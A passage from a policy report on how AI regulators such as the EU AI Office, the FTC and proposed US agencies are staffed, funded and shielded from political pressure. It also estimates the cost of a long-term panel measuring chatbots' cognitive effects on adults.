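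JCOTS also proposes a review, after one year, of the information that a new law produces. That may be long enough to find out whether companies submit usable incident reports. Detecting a gradual harm would take a much longer study, and the federal proposals don't provide one for adults. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress, would fund four years of research on chatbots and mental health, but only in minors. The bill would also prevent states from passing their own laws on the same subjects.

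The effect of reviewing a law depends on what happens to the law if the evidence is still unclear. If it expires unless someone proves harm, companies that hold the data have a reason not to look for any. Keeping the law until they show that it is unnecessary gives them a reason to run the tests, and to share the results that favour them. Legislators could therefore keep an inexpensive safeguard in force until companies have published the results of tests that they registered in advance, including unfavourable ones.

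## Staff, money and independence

Public bodies need staff and money to enforce these laws, and most have little of either to spare for chatbots. A body looking for gradual harm also needs funding that lasts for years and the freedom to publish results that ministers or companies may dislike.

### Who works on AI

Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of these had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. McNeil reports that the office is adding 38 people, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes about 40 contract posts that should become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts, in which case the office will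 have roughly 180 staff once it fills them.

Two units of the EU AI Office do much of its enforcement. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other examines how companies manage the risks of the most advanced models. Together they have 71 people, so 40 more would bring them to about 111. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

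The FTC is much larger but is shrinking. Its staffing history shows 1,292 full-time posts in 2024 and 1,225 in 2025, and it requests 1,183 in its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). These staff handle work ranging from mergers to telephone scams. The agency wants more money for 2027, which its chairman told MLex (2026) it needs for expensive lawsuits and for hiring antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals.

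Other bodies also spread their staff and money thinly. Ofcom has about 1,500 people, but they regulate telephones, broadcasting and post as well as online safety. The European Ombudsman has around 75 positions to handle complaints about every EU institution. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has had basic funding of A$42.5 million a year since 2023, and much of its work concerns abusive images and bullying.

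A body that wants to detect cognitive harm needs psychologists, epidemiologists and survey statisticians. Cybersecurity specialists can test whether a model helps hackers, but few will know how much people improve on a memory test just by taking it a second time. The AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, but the AI Act requires its members to have expertise in AI, so a specialist in skill loss might not qualify. Hiring 10 people with this training would probably help more than hiring 40 with the same backgrounds as existing staff.

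The UK AI Security Institute has made a better start, since it has surveyed the public about emotional support from chatbots. It began with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. At least two AI Office employees moved to the institute in 2025. But the institute is part of a government department and has no power to regulate companies.

### Missing national authorities

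Every EU country had to name its AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, including a single point of contact for the public and other authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the European Commission's list had contacts for only eight of the 27 countries. A country missing from the list may still have chosen an authority. But in August 2026, a year after the deadline, the Commission was still warning that effective enforcement would depend on governments designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

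*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* examined the delays a week before the deadline, when 13 countries had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted a law to implement the Act. In France, officials reportedly struggled to divide the powers between existing bodies. Luxembourg's parliament was still reviewing a bill that the government had sent it months earlier. In Germany, an early election slowed the work.

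The gap has little effect on complaints about ChatGPT, which the AI Office supervises. The gap matters more for companion apps that small companies build on someone else's model, because national authorities supervise most of these apps. If Owen had used such an app in a country with no contact point, his wife might not have known where to complain.

### Where the money comes from

A regulator's source of money affects which cases it can afford and whom it has reason to please.

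| Source | Example | Who could starve the body | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | FTC | Legislators who cut its budget | Leaders avoid cases that powerful politicians dislike |
| Levy on regulated firms | European Commission's work under the DSA | Firms that challenge the levy, or legislators who cap it | Firms that pay most demand a say over priorities |
| Fines that the body keeps | None of the bodies compared here | Firms that comply, settle cheaply or appeal for years | The body pursues whatever pays, not what does most harm |

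Congress cut the FTC's budget by about 10%, from $425.7 million in 2025 to $383.6 million in 2026. Companies pay the agency a fee when they notify it of a large merger, and the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* projected that these fees would rise by about $30 million. But it also requested $73 million less from taxpayers, so fees would supply 82% of the budget, up from 67% the year before.

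Fees protect a regulator from cuts only if the law also lets it spend them. The Federal Communications Commission, another American regulator without that protection, collects fees from the industries it oversees but still asks Congress how much it may collect and spend. TV Technology's *FCC Plans Spending, Regulatory Fee Revenue Reductions in FY 2027* reports that the commission plans to cut its staff from 1,404 to 1,294.

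Yearly budgets also discourage long studies. A 6(b) study may span five budgets before it produces a result, and an agency facing a cut will find it easier to drop the study than a lawsuit that is about to reach court.

Under the DSA, the largest online services pay the European Commission a supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous year. A company with €10 billion in profit pays at most €5 million, and a company that makes a loss pays nothing. This is an odd rule for AI, because a chatbot company can have hundreds of millions of users and still lose money. The fee also funds only work under the DSA, not enforcement of the AI Act.

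Companies can also challenge levies in court. In September 2025, Meta and TikTok won a case against their DSA fees because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this. In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom charge large online services for the cost of regulating them. Ofcom's income from a company therefore doesn't depend on finding that the company did wrong.

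Fines would be the worst way to fund this work. The FTC passes civil penalties to the US Treasury, and the European Commission's fines go into the general EU budget. Suppose a regulator kept its fines instead. An investigation into missing age checks might cost €1 million and have an 80% chance of producing a €10 million fine, for an expected gain of €7 million. A study of skill loss might cost €10 million and have a 5% chance of producing a €35 million fine, for an expected loss of €8.25 million. The regulator would have a financial reason not to start the study, even if skill loss affected far more people than the missing age checks did.

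### Who can dismiss the people in charge

FTC commissioners serve seven-year terms, and until recently a president could remove one early only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). In March 2025, President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The administration gave Slaughter none of these reasons and said only that her continued service was inconsistent with its priorities (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

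On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Trump had acted lawfully, overturning a 1935 precedent. A president can now remove FTC commissioners, and the heads of many other agencies, without giving a reason. In April, the FTC approved the release of its budget request by two votes to none, although a full commission has five members. Commissioners who lose a vote can publish their objections, so without dissenters, outsiders lose one way to learn that the agency dropped a case for a bad reason.

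One democratic argument for the ruling is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner with a seven-year term, so they have someone to blame if the FTC fails. But gradual harm may not appear within a president's term. The threat of dismissal also makes an investigation look political even when it has good grounds. The FTC's demands to Anthropic in October followed documented security incidents, but the administration had been in dispute with the company for months. A company in that position can more plausibly claim that the regulator is punishing it.

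The Court left some exceptions. In a separate case, it did not let Trump remove a Federal Reserve official, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. It also left room to protect an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as the National Law Review quotes the opinion. An office that only measured people's thinking and could not issue orders or fines might have a better legal claim to protection than a regulator, though nobody has tested this in court.

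Such an office would also need protection from political pressure. In August 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak employment figures. A statistician who reported that AI, a popular and strategically important industry, was weakening people's reasoning could expect similar pressure. The GAO is better protected, because it belongs to Congress and its head serves for 15 years, but it audits programmes and does not run national surveys.

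The AI Office has no separate board whose members could resist pressure. It is part of the European Commission's technology department, which also promotes European AI and pays for new computing facilities. The Office's lead scientific adviser works on "innovation and adoption" as well as on testing models. Publishing a finding that AI harms users would therefore be awkward for the department. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and its fines on American technology companies have irritated the US president.

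In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compare keeping the work inside the European Commission, moving it to an arm's-length agency, and dividing it between the two. They prefer dividing it because that would balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other options. For cognitive harm, an obvious division is for the agency to measure effects and the Commission to enforce the law.

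The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates advanced AI models, has had unstable leadership. In April 2026 the department dropped its plan to have a former Anthropic researcher lead the centre and chose Chris Fall instead, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall had left by late July.

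Recruiting from AI companies is hard to avoid, because they employ many of the people who understand the models. It becomes a problem when officials expect to go back. Someone whose contract with the AI Office ends next year has a reason not to antagonise a future employer. Governments can require a waiting period before officials join a company they supervised, but a long unpaid one discourages applicants. Epidemiologists and survey statisticians are less of a risk, since most can find work outside the AI industry.

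### Designing for distrust

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions. Elections and courts, for example, guard against people in power who are mistaken or self-interested. Legal scholars have used this idea to derive six principles for overseeing AI: officials should give reasons for decisions, serve limited terms, decide in groups, have limited powers, answer to courts and work in the open.

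Three bills before the US Congress in late 2026 show how hard it is to follow all six. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards.

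The bills do worst on the principle of **deciding in groups**. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July gave the secretary similar emergency powers. The president can fire the secretary at any time. A bipartisan commission would be slower, but a single phone call would be less likely to change its decision. After the Supreme Court's ruling, though, Congress would find it hard to stop a president from removing its members.

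They do best on **limited powers**. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a state could still act if the federal regulator did nothing. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). MONITOR and FRONTIER would also have independent organisations test models, which separates the tester from the official who decides. But if companies choose and pay these organisations, the testers will have the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

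Limited terms matter most for the SAFE AI Act's evaluators. By working inside a company every day, they will learn things they couldn't learn from documents, but they may also come to see its problems as its managers do. American bank regulators, who place examiners inside large banks, rotate the lead examiners for this reason. Congress could similarly limit evaluators to two or three years at one AI company.

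Making developers **answer to courts** would help some victims but probably not Owen. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as breaking into a business's computers. Owen was using the chatbot himself, so a court might decide he was not a third party.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, companies could remove sensitive passages from their public reports, but the regulator would receive the full text. To keep the regulator's work open, Congress could require it to publish its reasons whenever it lets a company withhold research on users. Congress could also make it explain every decision not to investigate a risk, because a regulator is more likely to neglect gradual harm than to police it too aggressively.

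A well-designed regulator can still fail for lack of money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill created the new regulator in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its head without Senate confirmation. The bill provided no budget and no special power to hire experts, but gave the office 180 days to write most of its rules. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and allowed higher pay for technical staff.

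The bills would also leave out much of the chatbot market. The July bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A companion app can run on a much smaller model and still encourage a delusion. The earlier draft focused on severe dangers such as cyberattacks, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and its evaluators would then have to deal with hacking and loss of control before they turned to effects on writing skills.

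### One AI regulator or several bodies

Novelli and colleagues also compare three ways to organise enforcement within a country. A new AI agency could recruit people with the right skills, but it takes a long time to set up and may not understand individual industries. An existing regulator can start sooner and knows its own industry, but it may quarrel with other regulators over responsibility or neglect problems outside that industry. The third is a "competence centre" inside an existing regulator, where lawyers, computer scientists and others work together on particular cases. Most European governments seem to prefer existing bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found this pattern in the 14 national plans available in July 2025, which often divided market surveillance among several authorities.

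If nobody looked for cognitive harm, a single AI regulator would clearly be at fault. But urgent dangers would compete with slow ones for its budget. An agency that has just learned that a model can break into hospital computer systems will not keep its best analysts on a ten-year study of how AI affects reasoning. The AI Office's emphasis on cybersecurity suggests that this competition has already begun, although cybersecurity may well deserve priority.

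When several bodies share oversight, each can protect its own speciality, but all may assume another is responsible. Health agencies know about psychosis, education ministries test pupils, and consumer regulators can obtain company records. None of them would naturally test whether a 45-year-old charity worker can still structure an argument. A children's bill co-sponsored by Senators Schiff and Curtis would direct federal agencies to study how chatbots affect mental health and development, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The bill would fill part of this gap, but only for children.

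A national statistics office is probably the best body to measure cognitive effects. It already knows how to recruit a random sample, keep people's answers confidential and ask the same questions for decades. It has no cases to win and no industry to promote, so it has less reason than a regulator to find harm or to overlook it. Health agencies should keep the records of acute harm, because they already deal with the patients.

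The law would have to name these owners, set a date for the first results and specify which regulator must respond to those results. Otherwise every regulator could reasonably regard a worrying decline as someone else's job.

### What a test panel would cost

The ABCD Study shows roughly what it costs to test people year after year. In 2020, the National Institutes of Health committed nearly $290 million to follow the study's roughly 12,000 children for another seven years, or about $41 million a year. That is about $3,500 per child each year. At that rate, a panel of 10,000 adults would cost about $35 million a year.

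That figure is probably too high, because the ABCD Study includes brain scans and a panel would not need them. Suppose a home visit costs $700, the participant receives $150, and marking the written test costs $50. The visits would then cost $9 million a year. Another $6 million might pay for the logging software, new test questions and about 25 staff, for a total of $15 million. These prices are guesses, but an American panel would probably cost between the two totals.

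| Budget for comparison | Amount | Panel at $15 million | Panel at $35 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2026 | $383.6 million | 4% | 9% |
| AI regulator in the draft before FRONTIER, per year | $100 million | 15% | 35% |
| AI Office, 2025 figure | $55 million | 27% | 64% |

Neither the AI Office nor a new American regulator could pay for a panel without giving up much of its other work, but the cost is small for a national government. The FTC's 2027 budget request is about $43 million higher than its 2026 budget, and that increase alone is more than even the expensive version of the panel would cost. If around half of America's 270 million adults use chatbots, the panel would cost between 11 and 26 cents per user per year. A levy on chatbot companies could cover that if it were based on their number of users, so that loss-making companies would pay too.

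The panel would need a funding commitment for several years, as the ABCD Study received. The statistics office could manage a 10% budget cut in one year by testing fewer people and accepting a larger margin of error. But if Congress cancelled a whole round, nobody could later find out how well the panel's members had been thinking that year.
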